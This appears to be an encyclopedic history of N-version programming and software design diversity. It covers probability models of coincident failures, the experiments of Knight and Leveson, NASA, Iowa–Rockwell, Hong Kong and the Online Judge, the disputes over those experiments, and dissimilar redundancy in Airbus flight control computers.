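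Eckhardt and Lee drew all the versions from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. A method here means the whole set of constraints on a team, including its programming language and testing procedures. Different constraints make different programs likely, so each method has its own difficulty function.

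Call the functions *θ*A and *θ*B. On a particular input, a version written by method A and a version written by method B both fail with probability *θ*A(*x*) × *θ*B(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives

*P*(both fail) = *E*[*θ*A*θ*B] = *E*[*θ*A]*E*[*θ*B] + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult under one method tend to be difficult under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. If the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance of *θ* and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

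In the worked example, suppose method A has a difficulty of 0.1 on one input in a hundred, and method B has the same difficulty on a different hundredth of the inputs. A version written by method A and one written by method B then never fail together. If a tenth of A's difficult inputs are also difficult under B, both versions fail on ten inputs per million. That is a tenth of the rate for two versions written by the same method, but ten times the rate if failures were independent. To match independence, the methods could share only one in a hundred of their difficult inputs.

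Reducing overlap below the level expected from independence would also gain little. Independent programs would fail together only once per million, so eliminating all overlap would remove just that one joint failure, whereas complete overlap would add 99.

The mixed pair has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. Since (*θ*A − *θ*B)² cannot be negative, *E*[*θ*A*θ*B] is never more than the average of *E*[*θ*A²] and *E*[*θ*B²]. If pairs written only by method A and pairs written only by method B are equally reliable, a mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. Littlewood and colleagues therefore regard the Eckhardt–Lee model as the pessimistic extreme and expect real teams always to differ in some way that affects their mistakes.

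### What forced diversity has to change

Forced diversity means requiring teams to work differently, instead of relying on separation to make their programs differ. It can produce a negative covariance only if the requirement changes which inputs make the programs fail, because programs that look different may still fail on the same inputs.

The straight-line check in the launch interceptor task illustrates this. Some programmers measured an angle and forgot that it could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Another team measuring the same angle in a different programming language could still forget the same case. Asking that team to calculate the area of the triangle would help more, because the area is zero whenever the points lie on a line, whatever their order. Rounding might still cause errors in the area calculation, but on different inputs.

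Littlewood and Miller described a method as a series of decisions, and showed that different decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently. For systems that need only one working version, they also proved that, other things being equal, spreading the versions evenly over the available methods is best. With five versions and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than a split of three, one and one.

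They found no such simple rule for a majority vote among three versions. Suppose there are three awkward inputs. Versions written by method A always fail on the first and second, those written by method B on the second and third, and those written by method C on the first and third. If one version comes from each method, two of the three are wrong on every one of these inputs, so the vote fails on all three inputs. If all three versions come from method A, the vote fails on only two. Forced diversity can therefore make a majority vote worse even when all the methods are equally reliable.

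Mixing methods can also backfire with a pair of versions if one method is worse than the other. Suppose method A has a difficulty of 0.1 on one input in a hundred and 0 elsewhere. Method B has a difficulty of 0.2 on those inputs, 0.5 on a different one in a hundred, and 0 elsewhere. Most of B's failures occur on inputs where A never fails, but the two versions in a mixed pair still fail together twice as often as two versions written by method A.

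Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. The second result shows that negative correlation is possible, but Littlewood and colleagues described the case as rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

### Averages and particular programs

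Neither model provides a way to obtain suitable difficulty functions. Littlewood and colleagues advise choosing methods that are equally good overall but strongest on different kinds of input, but engineers seldom know whether their methods fit that description. They may know which mistakes a method encourages, but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. The choices also interact. Two languages and two test methods give four combinations, and engineers can't predict how the combinations will differ just from knowing how the languages differ and how the test methods differ.

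Testing also complicates the models because it changes the programs. Popov and Littlewood extended the models to cover debugging in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. They examined the trade-off that debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

The models also do not predict how a particular pair of programs will behave. Estimating *θ* for even one input would require many separately written programs, and a project that pays for two or three does not have enough. Bishop and Strigini knew of no credible way to estimate difficulty for a specific safety application.

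A similar formula applies to two finished programs, but the only uncertainty is which input comes next. Each program either fails on a given input or does not, so its "difficulty" is always 1 or 0. Two programs that fail on entirely separate inputs fail together less often than independent programs would, even if their programmers used the same method. Eckhardt and Lee pointed out that such a pair does not contradict their theorem, which concerns the average over all pairs. Most pairs in a population may be independent or better while the average is worse, because a few bad pairs account for most of the joint failures.

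An engineer with two versions that each fail once in a thousand inputs therefore cannot claim that the pair fails once in a million. The engineer has to test the pair together, which takes a long time. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. For a rate of at most one in a million, the same calculation gives about 4.6 million tests.

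The average can also understate the value of a second version. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which adding a second version halves the mean failure rate but cuts the rate that 99% of systems stay below to a tenth. This could happen if the good versions all fail on the same inputs, while the extra faults in the bad versions are scattered. The second version would then mainly protect against getting a bad one.

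### The PODS fault pairs

The Project on Diverse Software, or PODS, let researchers measure dependence between individual faults. Three teams, in England, Norway and Finland, had each written a simple program to protect a nuclear reactor. According to Bishop, comparing the finished programs revealed only faults that came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five occurred in a single version and two were common to two versions.

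In a follow-up experiment, the researchers went back to early versions of the programs, which also contained programming mistakes. They modified them so that they could switch on individual faults, and measured how often each fault caused a failure and how often each pair of faults caused a coincident failure. They then calculated a dependency factor for every pair:

*D* = *P*ab / (*P*a × *P*b).

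*P*a and *P*b are the probabilities that each of the two faults causes a failure, and *P*ab is the probability that both cause a failure on the same input. *D* is 1 for independent faults, higher for faults that tend to cause failures together, and lower for faults that tend to cause them on different inputs. The results ranged from strong positive to strong negative correlation, and the extremes were well outside the 95% limits for independence.

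The strongly negative pairs came from similar functions in two programs, where each function calculated a value of either 1 or 0. One function failed only by giving 1 instead of 0, and the other only by giving 0 instead of 1. Inputs that were difficult for one function were therefore safe for the other, which Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible in theory.

Most of the strongly positive pairs involved the known common faults from the specification. But some groups of apparently unrelated faults had almost the same high dependency factor, although their inputs, causes and failure rates had little in common.

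### Errors hidden behind an OR gate

The explanation was error masking. In two of these groups, the faults affected the same output, which the program calculated as the logical OR of several conditions. An OR gives 1 if any of its conditions is true, so a condition that is correctly true masks one that is wrongly true. The mistake affects the output only when all the conditions should be false.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let *P*0 be the probability that the correct output is 0. Suppose that one program wrongly sets a condition to true with probability *a*, another program wrongly sets a different condition to true with probability *b*, and these errors are independent of each other and of the correct output. The first program fails with probability *aP*0 and the second with probability *bP*0. Both fail with probability *abP*0, because the same inputs expose both errors.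 The dependency factor is therefore

*D* = *abP*0 / (*aP*0 × *bP*0) = 1/*P*0.

The error rates *a* and *b* cancel out, which is why unrelated faults had nearly the same factor. Bishop compared the OR to a shutter that opens in both programs together because the same inputs control it. If *P*0 is 0.01 and both internal error rates are 0.1, the result matches the worked example, with a difficulty of 0.1 on one input in a hundred and a dependency factor of 100. The variation in difficulty then comes from the logic of the task, not from any shared misunderstanding among the programmers.

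Other operations can hide errors in the same way, including AND, choosing the largest or smallest of several values, and IF statements that use one result and ignore another. Bishop expected some masking in every program, because it can occur whenever a calculation reduces many values to fewer.

The launch interceptor task contains many OR operations. A geometric condition holds if any suitable set of points in the list satisfies it, so a mistake about one set is masked if another set correctly satisfies the condition. Bishop reported that masking could produce dependency factors of one or two orders of magnitude in this task, and suggested that the experiment might be something of a "worst case". Knight and Leveson's average pair of programs failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, which is within that range.

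This is a good reason not to expect the same amount of dependence in other programs. It does not show that masking caused most of the dependence in the experiment, where several programmers also made the same mistakes. Later experiments with inertial navigation and automatic landing programs, which have little scope for masking, still found dependent failures.

Bishop described another mechanism in the navigation programs. One part of each program had to detect faulty sensors so that the rest of the program could ignore them. Two versions had different faults in this part, but both were likely to use the wrong set of sensors when a sensor's status changed, which could cause a burst of coincident failures.

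## Criticism, repeat experiments and the case for one good version, 1986–2008

The strongest critics of the Knight–Leveson experiment were Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the 27 programs failed together because the experimenters used a casual process, and that a stricter one would have given a different result. If they were right, a well-run project could avoid coincident failures. But if some inputs are harder than others, as the probability models assume, good management can make failures rarer without making the remaining ones independent. Knight and Leveson replied publicly in 1990, after trying to settle the matter privately. By then other groups had run similar experiments, and their results are better evidence than either side's arguments.

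### Objections to the experiment

Avizienis held that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming. He called the method a rigorous process and wrote that their figures measured only their "casual programming process" and their "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his papers of 1977 and 1985, in which the method meant writing several versions independently. The stricter process came from a UCLA study three years after their experiment. Their reply answers the charge that they tested something else, but the stricter process might still work better.

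Control over communication was central to the newer process. As Avizienis described it, programmers send every question in writing to a coordinating team, which answers one team or all of them and keeps a record. If two versions turn out to have related faults, investigators can search the record for a "fault leak", such as a casual conversation that carried a mistake from one team to another. Avizienis and Lyu objected that the Knight–Leveson experiment had no such protocol. Knight and Leveson answered that their protocol was identical and that their 1986 paper described it. Some of their programmers also worked 3,000 miles apart and did not know one another, yet all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, so leaks are an unlikely explanation.

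The critics also pointed to differences in working conditions. Knight and Leveson's students had each written a program alone as a class project, whereas UCLA's programmers worked in pairs for 12 weeks in the summer and earned a research assistant's full-time salary. Knight and Leveson could not see why pay, the season or two extra weeks would make similar mistakes less likely. They accepted that professionals might produce different results, but not necessarily fewer coincident failures, since students' errors might well be more random than professionals'.

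Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few, and random test inputs unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would be inadequate for such software, but said he had misunderstood it. The students had tested their own programs before submitting them. The 200 inputs were used only to check that a program was fit for the experiment, and the million random inputs simulated years of use. Knight and Leveson added that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in Kelly's earlier experiment at UCLA. They conceded that the comparison may be unfair, because Kelly may have chosen his 100 inputs to be difficult.

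Joseph also disputed how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted a triple as failing whenever at least two versions were wrong, but a voter passes on a wrong output only if wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed; otherwise, a program could reach any level of reliability by aborting every time. The right definition depends on whether the system can stop safely when its versions disagree.

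### Identical faults and coincident failures

The critics' main counterexample was UCLA's six-language study, by Avizienis, Lyu and Schutz. Six teams worked from the same specification, each writing an automatic landing program in a different language. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Later testing revealed five more faults, including one identical pair, and code inspection revealed another six, all unrelated. Avizienis and Lyu concluded that similar errors were rare and that their results differed from Knight and Leveson's.

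However, UCLA counted identical faults, whereas Knight and Leveson counted coincident failures, which different faults can also cause. A low count of identical faults therefore does not imply a low count of coincident failures. Knight and Leveson found no test of independence in the published UCLA papers, and no failure rates that could be used to perform one.

Six versions are also too few to reveal many shared mistakes. The most widespread fault in the Knight–Leveson programs occurred in 4 of the 27, or about 15%. If each of six teams had a 15% chance of making a particular mistake, two or more teams would make it only about 22% of the time.

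UCLA's fault counts also look less favourable after acceptance than before it. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, 2 were identical to each other, as were 2 of the 5 that testing found afterwards. Five faults are too few to prove anything, but the Karlsruhe reactor experiment showed a similar pattern, in which testing removed individual slips more readily than the mistakes that teams were likely to share.

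The disagreement arose because the founding conjecture was vague. It held that similar errors would have a "low probability" but did not specify how low, so no experiment could refute it. Knight and Leveson tested independence because it has an exact meaning and because some engineers assumed it in practice. Avizienis dismissed their approach as "premature preoccupation with numerical results". Knight and Leveson found it surprising that he thought it too early for numbers when he already accepted using the method in commercial aircraft.

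### How much the specification should prescribe

Avizienis and Lyu also argued that the launch interceptor task was too small to allow real variety. Its specification had 6 pages and one student had programmed it in 327 lines, whereas UCLA's landing task had a 64-page specification and took at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, since even a medium-sized industrial program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. Their specification was short because they had deliberately left out everything about algorithms and implementation.

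Knight and Leveson argued that UCLA's long specification had made the six programs too similar. It prescribed the exact algorithms for basic operations such as integrators and filters. The UCLA researchers themselves reported that programmers generally followed the specification's diagrams from top to bottom, and that one part of the logic was "overspecified". The programs also had to output certain intermediate results for comparison, which determined how they divided up the calculation. If one version failed, the system could repair it by copying in values from the others, so all six had to store the same internal variables. Knight and Leveson considered the six designs practically identical, and were not surprised that comparing the programs with one another revealed few identical faults.

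Some of these constraints are hard to avoid. Bishop gave the example of a railway interlocking with two approaching trains. It is equally safe to stop either train and let the other pass, but all the versions must choose the same one. Programs that make decisions from imprecise measurements have a similar problem, because two correct programs can compute values on opposite sides of a threshold. Engineers therefore must specify points at which the versions compare results and agree on one. Bishop thought it unclear how much this reduces diversity, since most of the faults in the experiments came from difficulties with the specification or gaps in the programmers' knowledge.

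Neither side measured diversity. Knight and Leveson described the programs in their experiment as very different in structure and algorithms, but acknowledged that this was an informal opinion and that diversity had no precise definition.

### The NASA four-university experiment

In 1985 NASA sponsored a larger experiment in which 20 two-person teams of graduate students at four universities wrote Pascal programs for an aircraft navigation instrument. The instrument has eight accelerometers, two on each of four triangular faces. Each program had to detect faulty sensors and estimate the aircraft's acceleration from the rest. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the finished programs went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests before running on more than 900,000 inputs that simulated operation.

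Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the analysis in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). According to Knight and Leveson, it confirmed that the versions did not fail independently. The result matters especially in the dispute because the teams had used a method close to UCLA's and Kelly was one of the analysts.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced the failures to the programmers' misconceptions. The most widespread misconception affected five versions from three universities. Each program makes six checks, one for the consistency of each pair of faces. If one face has a bad sensor, the three checks that involve it should fail, and the program can identify the face they have in common. Sometimes a fourth check also fails, which the five teams had not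 allowed for.

Their programs went wrong in different ways. Two versions marked the whole instrument as failed, and another two identified no faulty face. The fifth tested the faces in a fixed order and went wrong in only 3 of the 15 ways in which four of the six checks can fail. All five faults came from the same overlooked case and could cause failures on the same inputs, but a search for identical code would have missed the connection.

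Voting helped more in some sensor states than in others. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives average failure rates for six states, shown here per million inputs.

| Sensors that had already failed | New sensor failure | Single version | Triple | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3-fold |
| None | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4-fold |
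| One | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1-fold |
| One | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64-fold |
| Two | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9-fold |
| Two | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12-fold |

Published summaries of the experiment therefore differ. Bishop says that the average triple failed only 4 times less often than a single version, which is close to the figure for an instrument with no failed sensors. Weighting all six states equally gives a reduction of about 13 times. Knight and Leveson's 1990 table, based on a then unpublished report, implies a reduction of 30 times. The fourfold figure is the most relevant for an instrument that works normally most of the time.

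Individual triples also varied widely around the average. According to Bishop, between 60% and 80% of triples masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while a tenth reduced the failure rate by 20% or less.

### The Iowa–Rockwell experiment

Lyu and He tried to improve the process in an experiment by the University of Iowa and the aerospace company Rockwell, again using aircraft flight control as the task. UCLA's two pairs of identical faults had come from illegible text in the specification and from a team's failure to act on a change to it, so the new rules required the coordinator to check that every team had made each change. The specification was also clearer, and teams asked an average of 11 questions about it, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment, where the coordinator could become overloaded.

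Bishop reported that the programs had about 0.5 faults per thousand lines after one acceptance test and 0.05 after a second, compared with about 3 in the Knight–Leveson programs and 1 in NASA's. With the versions from the first acceptance test, the average set of three failed about 13 times less often than a single version. If the voting system could also correct errors in a failed version, the set failed about 58 times less often.

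This is the best evidence for the critics' view that process matters. A clear specification, strict handling of changes and heavier testing left fewer faults for versions to share. The evidence does not show that the remaining failures were independent. Bishop attributes the improvement to better programs with fewer common faults, and the same measures would have improved a single program.

### How widely the same fault spread

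Bishop compared four experiments by counting the faults that occurred in more than one version and the largest number of versions that shared a fault. He also calculated how often at least two of three versions would have no faults. If a fraction *p* of versions has no faults, this probability is *p*²(3 − 2*p*).

| Experiment | Versions | Shared faults | Most versions with the same fault | Fault-free versions | Triples with a fault-free majority |
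|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight–Leveson | 27 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 13% |
| NASA | 20 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| UCLA six-language | 6 | 2 | 2 | Not given | Not given |
| Iowa–Rockwell, first acceptance test | 12 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 62% |
| Iowa–Rockwell, second acceptance test | 12 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 98% |

Bishop printed 68% instead of 62% for the first Iowa–Rockwell stage, but his formula gives the lower figure.

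The last column is pessimistic because it treats all faulty versions as having the same fault. Bishop also did a less pessimistic calculation in which only versions with the most widespread fault count against a triple. This raises the Knight–Leveson figure from 13% to 94% and the NASA figure from 50% to 84%. These higher figures are probably too optimistic, since different faults can still make versions fail on the same input.

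The counts also depend on when researchers make them. According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, system testing of NASA's 20 programs revealed 61 distinct faults, and similar faults occurred in as many as 14 versions. Most of these widely shared faults were trivial, and proper testing detected them easily. Only two of the seven similar faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

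### Mistakes in the specification

In the reactor protection project PODS, the extreme case, the teams were experienced and had good quality control, and every fault that remained at the end came from the requirements document. Most of these faults still occurred in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the same unclear passages differently. Most versions may therefore still be correct when a requirement is ambiguous, but a clear but wrong requirement would mislead every team that followed it.

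The PODS researchers also found that a wrong reference can hide a common fault. They had used the final programs as "perfect" versions to check others against, but a later cross-check revealed that these programs shared a fault. It had survived because the acceptance test was incorrect.

One remedy is to write several specifications, as Kelly and the PODS researchers did. Bishop was unsure of the benefit because two specifications may not describe quite the same program. He thought a project would in practice use one good specification, preferably in a fairly formal notation, since such notations reduced omissions and ambiguities in the experiments. Having several teams also helps because more people read the specification closely and ask about its gaps.

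Bishop warned that relying heavily on separate versions could produce software that very closely matches an incorrect specification. He suggested that it might make more sense to vary the system's functions, for example by protecting a plant in two physically different ways. He considered N-version programming a viable choice where that is impossible and the requirements are well established, as in railway interlocking.

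### Three ordinary versions or one good one

These experiments showed that voting usually helps, but they did not show whether it is worth the cost of writing a program three times. The same question now arises with AI programmers, where the alternative to voting is to use the best single model. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that separate versions are more reliable than one good program and are cost-effective in the long run, especially when failure is expensive.

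The argument does not require independent failures. Suppose that voting among three ordinary versions divides the failure probability of a single ordinary version by *r*, and that spending the same money on one better program divides it by *k*. Voting is then more reliable whenever *r* is greater than *k*. In the Knight–Leveson data *r* is about 19, so a single program would have to be more than about 19 times as reliable as the average version to beat voting. Hatton judged that the difference between ordinary and state-of-the-art software was too small to match the gain from voting.

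Hatton also concluded that the advantage grows as the required reliability rises. This conclusion depends on *r* increasing as the versions improve, as it would if failures were independent. Hatton assumed that *r* would also increase with dependent failures, but more slowly.

Littlewood and colleagues tested this assumption on existing data. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst Knight–Leveson versions one at a time and recalculated the average gain from voting.

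| Worst versions removed | Improvement from voting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19-fold |
| 1 | 11-fold |
| 4 | 7-fold |
| 6 | 19-fold |
| 9 | 47-fold |
| 15 | 92-fold |

They took this as support for Hatton's assumption, although the gain fell before it rose. It fell at first because removing version 22 took out many failures that voting had mostly masked.

The NASA data showed the opposite trend. In the three states without a new sensor failure, single versions failed on fewer than 100 inputs per million, and voting reduced the failure rate only two- to fivefold. The two largest reductions occurred in the states where single versions failed most often.

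Neither comparison closely imitates better programming. Nobody could have identified the worst Knight–Leveson versions without running very many inputs, and the NASA data compare the same programs on easier or harder inputs rather than better programs with worse ones. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that the data did not suit the question. Their own modelling suggested that dependence could either rise or fall as versions improve, and an earlier simulation by Djambazov and Popov had found that it rose. Littlewood and colleagues therefore concluded only that Hatton's claim that separate versions are always more cost-effective could not be trusted.

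Their criticism does not affect the simpler half of the argument, since a triple is still the better choice if *r* exceeds *k*. But the Knight–Leveson and NASA experiments did not measure *k*, because nobody gave a single team the budget of three teams.

Bishop treated the choice between one good version and several versions as a bet on whether programs contain any faults. If one version's chance of having a fault does not depend on the others, the formula for independent failures gives the odds. Voting therefore works best for programs that are already good, and it cannot replace careful development. It also protects against faults that only one version has, so it is more useful than the bet alone implies.

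Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently where the highest reliability is required. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures of critical airliner systems be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean at most one failure in a billion hours of flight.

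### Voting compared with testing

Testing is the obvious alternative use for the money. In 1990 Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with its alternatives. In it, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson used eight versions of a program to compare ways of tolerating faults with ways of finding and removing them. They found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures.

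Knight and Leveson used this finding against Kelly, who had suggested that related faults remain in versions that lack systematic testing. They explained it by saying that people who design tests are likely to overlook the same cases as the programmers. But the finding also counts against testing as an alternative to voting. If neither method deals well with shared mistakes, an engineer cannot expect to remove them by moving money from one to the other.

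Engineers can also use separate versions for testing, by investigating the inputs on which the versions disagree. When researchers repeated PODS using this method, called back-to-back testing, they found 31 of 33 distinct faults. But Bishop reports that the method found only 18 of 27 faults in launch interceptor programs and 123 of 270 in another experiment, about as many as other methods did.

Bishop thought the experiments' different procedures might partly explain the difference. The PODS researchers examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed, whereas researchers in the other experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified it. Investigating a disagreement can reveal a mistake that two of the programs share, which a vote would conceal. The PODS researchers also retested the programs after each correction, which exposed faults that earlier faults had hidden.

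### The NASA task repeated in Hong Kong

In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote new programs for NASA's navigation instrument. They worked in C from a corrected version of the specification. Cai and colleagues compared the results with NASA's.

Some of the mistakes were the same as 17 years earlier, despite the different country and programming language. Eleven of NASA's 20 teams and 4 of the 34 Hong Kong teams forgot to limit sensor readings to 12 bits. Teams in both experiments also made mistakes in initialising variables and in setting the threshold for faulty sensors. Display faults were the most common shared faults in both experiments, although the display was an easy part of the task. One display fault affected 13 of the Hong Kong versions. Cai and colleagues suggested that programmers had paid too little attention to the display.

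Acceptance testing removed all but a few faults. It used about 1,200 inputs, essentially the set NASA had used for certification. In 100,000 further tests, 30 of the 34 versions never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times, an average of 139 per version across all 34. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made three fail.

Cai and colleagues calculated that voting among three versions improved reliability about 15,000-fold, but they made a counting error. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible triples, as if each coincidence affected only one triple. Each pair of versions belongs to 32 triples, one for each of the other 32 versions. The average triple therefore failed 57 × 32 / 5,984 = 0.30 times in 100,000 inputs, an improvement of about 450-fold. The mistake also made triples look 11 times more reliable than pairs, although two versions failed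 together three times as often in a triple as in a pair. Their other estimate, 900- to 20,000-fold, relies on the same factor of 11.

A gain of 450-fold is still far larger than in the earlier experiments. The printed failure counts also allow a comparison with independence.

| Pair of versions | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
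| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 57 |

One pair of versions failed together three times as often as expected and another never failed together, so the individual pairs were not independent. But the total number of coincident failures was close to what independence predicts. Versions 22 and 29 failed under different sensor conditions. Every coincident failure involved version 34, the worst program in the set, which contained results copied in by hand for particular test inputs.

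Cai and colleagues credited the stable specification, better training and a cleaner process. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and with only four faulty versions the result could easily have been different. The result still supports the critics' point that careful development and testing can remove most shared faults, although the tests had an unusual advantage because the task was already 17 years old and its typical mistakes were known.

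### Thousands of programs from a contest website

Few of these experiments had more than 30 versions, and each covered a single task. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) used a much larger source, the University of Valladolid's Online Judge, a website that publishes programming problems and automatically checks submitted solutions. By May 2004 it had collected more than 2.5 million submissions to about 1,500 problems. Van der Meulen analysed more than 60 problems, usually with 2,500 or 10,000 test inputs each, and counted only each author's first submission.

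For one simple problem, 13,575 people submitted programs and 5,506 got it right the first time. The other 8,069 programs were wrong in about a thousand different ways. Only a few of these mistakes were common, and they accounted for much of the overlap in faults between programs.

Van der Meulen studied pairs of programs in which the system fails only if both fail. Like Littlewood and colleagues, he varied reliability by removing the worst programs from the set. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Failures became more correlated as the programs became more reliable, but for reliable programs, adding a second version still reduced the failure rate about 100-fold on average.

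This supports part of each side's case in the argument over Hatton. Dependence rose with reliability, as Littlewood and colleagues had warned it might. The gain remained large, but it was far below what independence would give. If two programs failed independently, each on one input in 10,000, they would fail together 10,000 times less often than either alone. Van der Meulen did not test majority voting, but at least two versions in a triple are wrong one to three times as often as both versions in a pair. A 100-fold gain for pairs therefore corresponds to a 33- to 100-fold gain for triples.

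Writing versions in two different languages (from C, C++ and Pascal) brought only a small benefit, although language affected some mistakes. Pascal programmers made almost no errors in simple counting loops, while C and C++ programmers made many.

Van der Meulen also tested a cheaper alternative, giving a single program checks that reject implausible outputs. These checks reduced failures much less, and less consistently, than a second version did, because it was largely luck whether a check matched the mistakes programmers made.

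The contest programs were much smaller than real control software, and little is known about their authors, whose average age was about 22. They also wrote for a website that told them whether a program was correct and let them try again, so some may have tested their first attempts less thoroughly than a professional would. The 100-fold figure is therefore more useful as evidence that a second version can help across many tasks than as an estimate of the gain to expect from a pair of safety-critical programs.

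## Dissimilar computers and software in aircraft flight control, 1980s to 2026

Aircraft manufacturers had to choose their designs while researchers were still arguing about whether separately written programs fail independently. Airbus used two different programs in the A310 in the early 1980s and four in the flight control computers of the A320, which entered service in 1988. Boeing planned to write the 777's flight control software in three languages but settled on one. NASA gave the Space Shuttle a second program from a different company. These designs are all forms of dissimilar redundancy, meaning duplicated equipment that deliberately differs in hardware, software or manufacturer. None is a plain majority vote among equal versions of one specification.

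### The A310 pair

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical orders to the actuators that move the control surfaces. The A310 was one of the first airliners to use digital computers for this, though only for the slats, flaps and spoilers on its wings. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (2006), by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, explains that one of these surfaces could cause a catastrophe if it moved without orders, but only gave the crew more work if it stopped responding. The system could therefore put itself in a safe state by switching off.

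According to Knight and Leveson, the slat and flap control ran its two programs on different microprocessors, each at its own pace, and continuously compared their outputs. If the outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a preset delay. Without some tolerance, two correct programs could cause a disconnection merely because they had read a changing input at slightly different moments.

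### Four programs in the A320

On the A320, computers control all the surfaces electrically, so switching off all the computers is not safe. Airbus kept the self-checking pair but installed several, so that another could take over when one switched off. The A320 has two computers called ELACs, for elevators and ailerons, and three called SECs, for spoilers and elevators. Two more computers, in the autopilot system, control the rudder. Each ELAC and SEC contains a command channel, which calculates the orders for the actuators, and a monitoring channel, which checks them. The channels have their own processors, memories and power supplies, and Airbus put them in one box mainly to make maintenance easier.

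Three engineers at Aerospatiale, the French partner in Airbus, describe the two types of computer in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the Motorola 68010 microprocessor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around the Intel 80186. Different teams designed the two types, which also differ in internal layout and functional specification. Each type has different software in its command and monitoring channels, so there are four software packages in all.

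Separate software in the two channels makes it less likely that both will calculate the same wrong command and send a surface out of control, while using different types of computer reduces the chance that one mistake will shut down all five.

Airbus wrote different specifications for its two types of computer, whereas Knight and Leveson had all their programmers work from the same one. The ELACs run elaborate control laws, which use measurements of the aircraft's motion to stabilise it and keep it within safe limits. The SECs run simpler laws, in which a surface moves in proportion to the stick. Traverse and colleagues consider the simpler computer more robust because it has less to do. For example, a mistake in specifying stall protection cannot affect a computer that has no stall protection. This design is closer to the functional variety that Bishop recommended than to N-version programming.

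The computers still have much in common. The two channels of each computer use basically the same hardware design, and both ELACs run the same pair of programs. The computers rely on the same set of units to measure airspeed and motion. Aerospatiale's engineers wrote the different functional specifications in one graphical language, SAO. Most of the A320's software specification was a direct copy of the functional specification, which avoided translation errors but meant that programmers would reproduce any mistake in the original.

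On later aircraft, separately programmed software increasingly came from different code generators. For the A340, Airbus generated part of the primary computer's software from the specification, using a different translator for each channel. Programmers wrote the secondary computer's software by hand. From the A340-600 onwards, a significant part of the software for both computers was generated by tools. On the A380, the two types of computer use different coding tools as well as different processors.

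Airbus also found that it could not leave hardware variety to chance. Fewer companies were making electronic components, so two design teams that chose their parts independently were increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. Traverse and colleagues describe a change from this "random" dissimilarity to a managed one, in which the two teams meet and agree to use different components. This kept the hardware designs more separate than independent choice had. Knight and Leveson had suggested that software might need the same treatment.

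### One fault on the A320

Suppose a software fault makes the command channel of the active ELAC move the elevators when the pilot has not touched the stick. The monitoring channel calculates where the elevators should be and compares this with where they are. It also compares its intermediate values with the command channel's.

A difference between the two channels counts as a failure only if it exceeds a threshold and lasts long enough. According to Briere and colleagues, the engineers had to make both limits wide enough to prevent needless disconnections, yet tight enough for the aircraft to tolerate any undetected error. They allowed for inaccurate sensors and the channels' slightly different timing. They then assessed how the largest undetectable errors would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure.

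Once the difference has lasted long enough, the channel that detected it opens relays that cut the computer's outside connections. It can also switch off the actuator's valve so that the faulty order no longer moves the surface. The shutdown does not depend on which channel was wrong, so an error in the monitoring channel also disables a healthy command channel.

Every computer continuously signals that it is healthy, and this signal stops when its outputs stop. The computer with the next highest priority then takes over, almost instantly and with little or no jerk. On the A320 this can be the other ELAC, and the pilot keeps the normal control laws. The aircraft performs normally with one failed computer and can fly safely with only one working.

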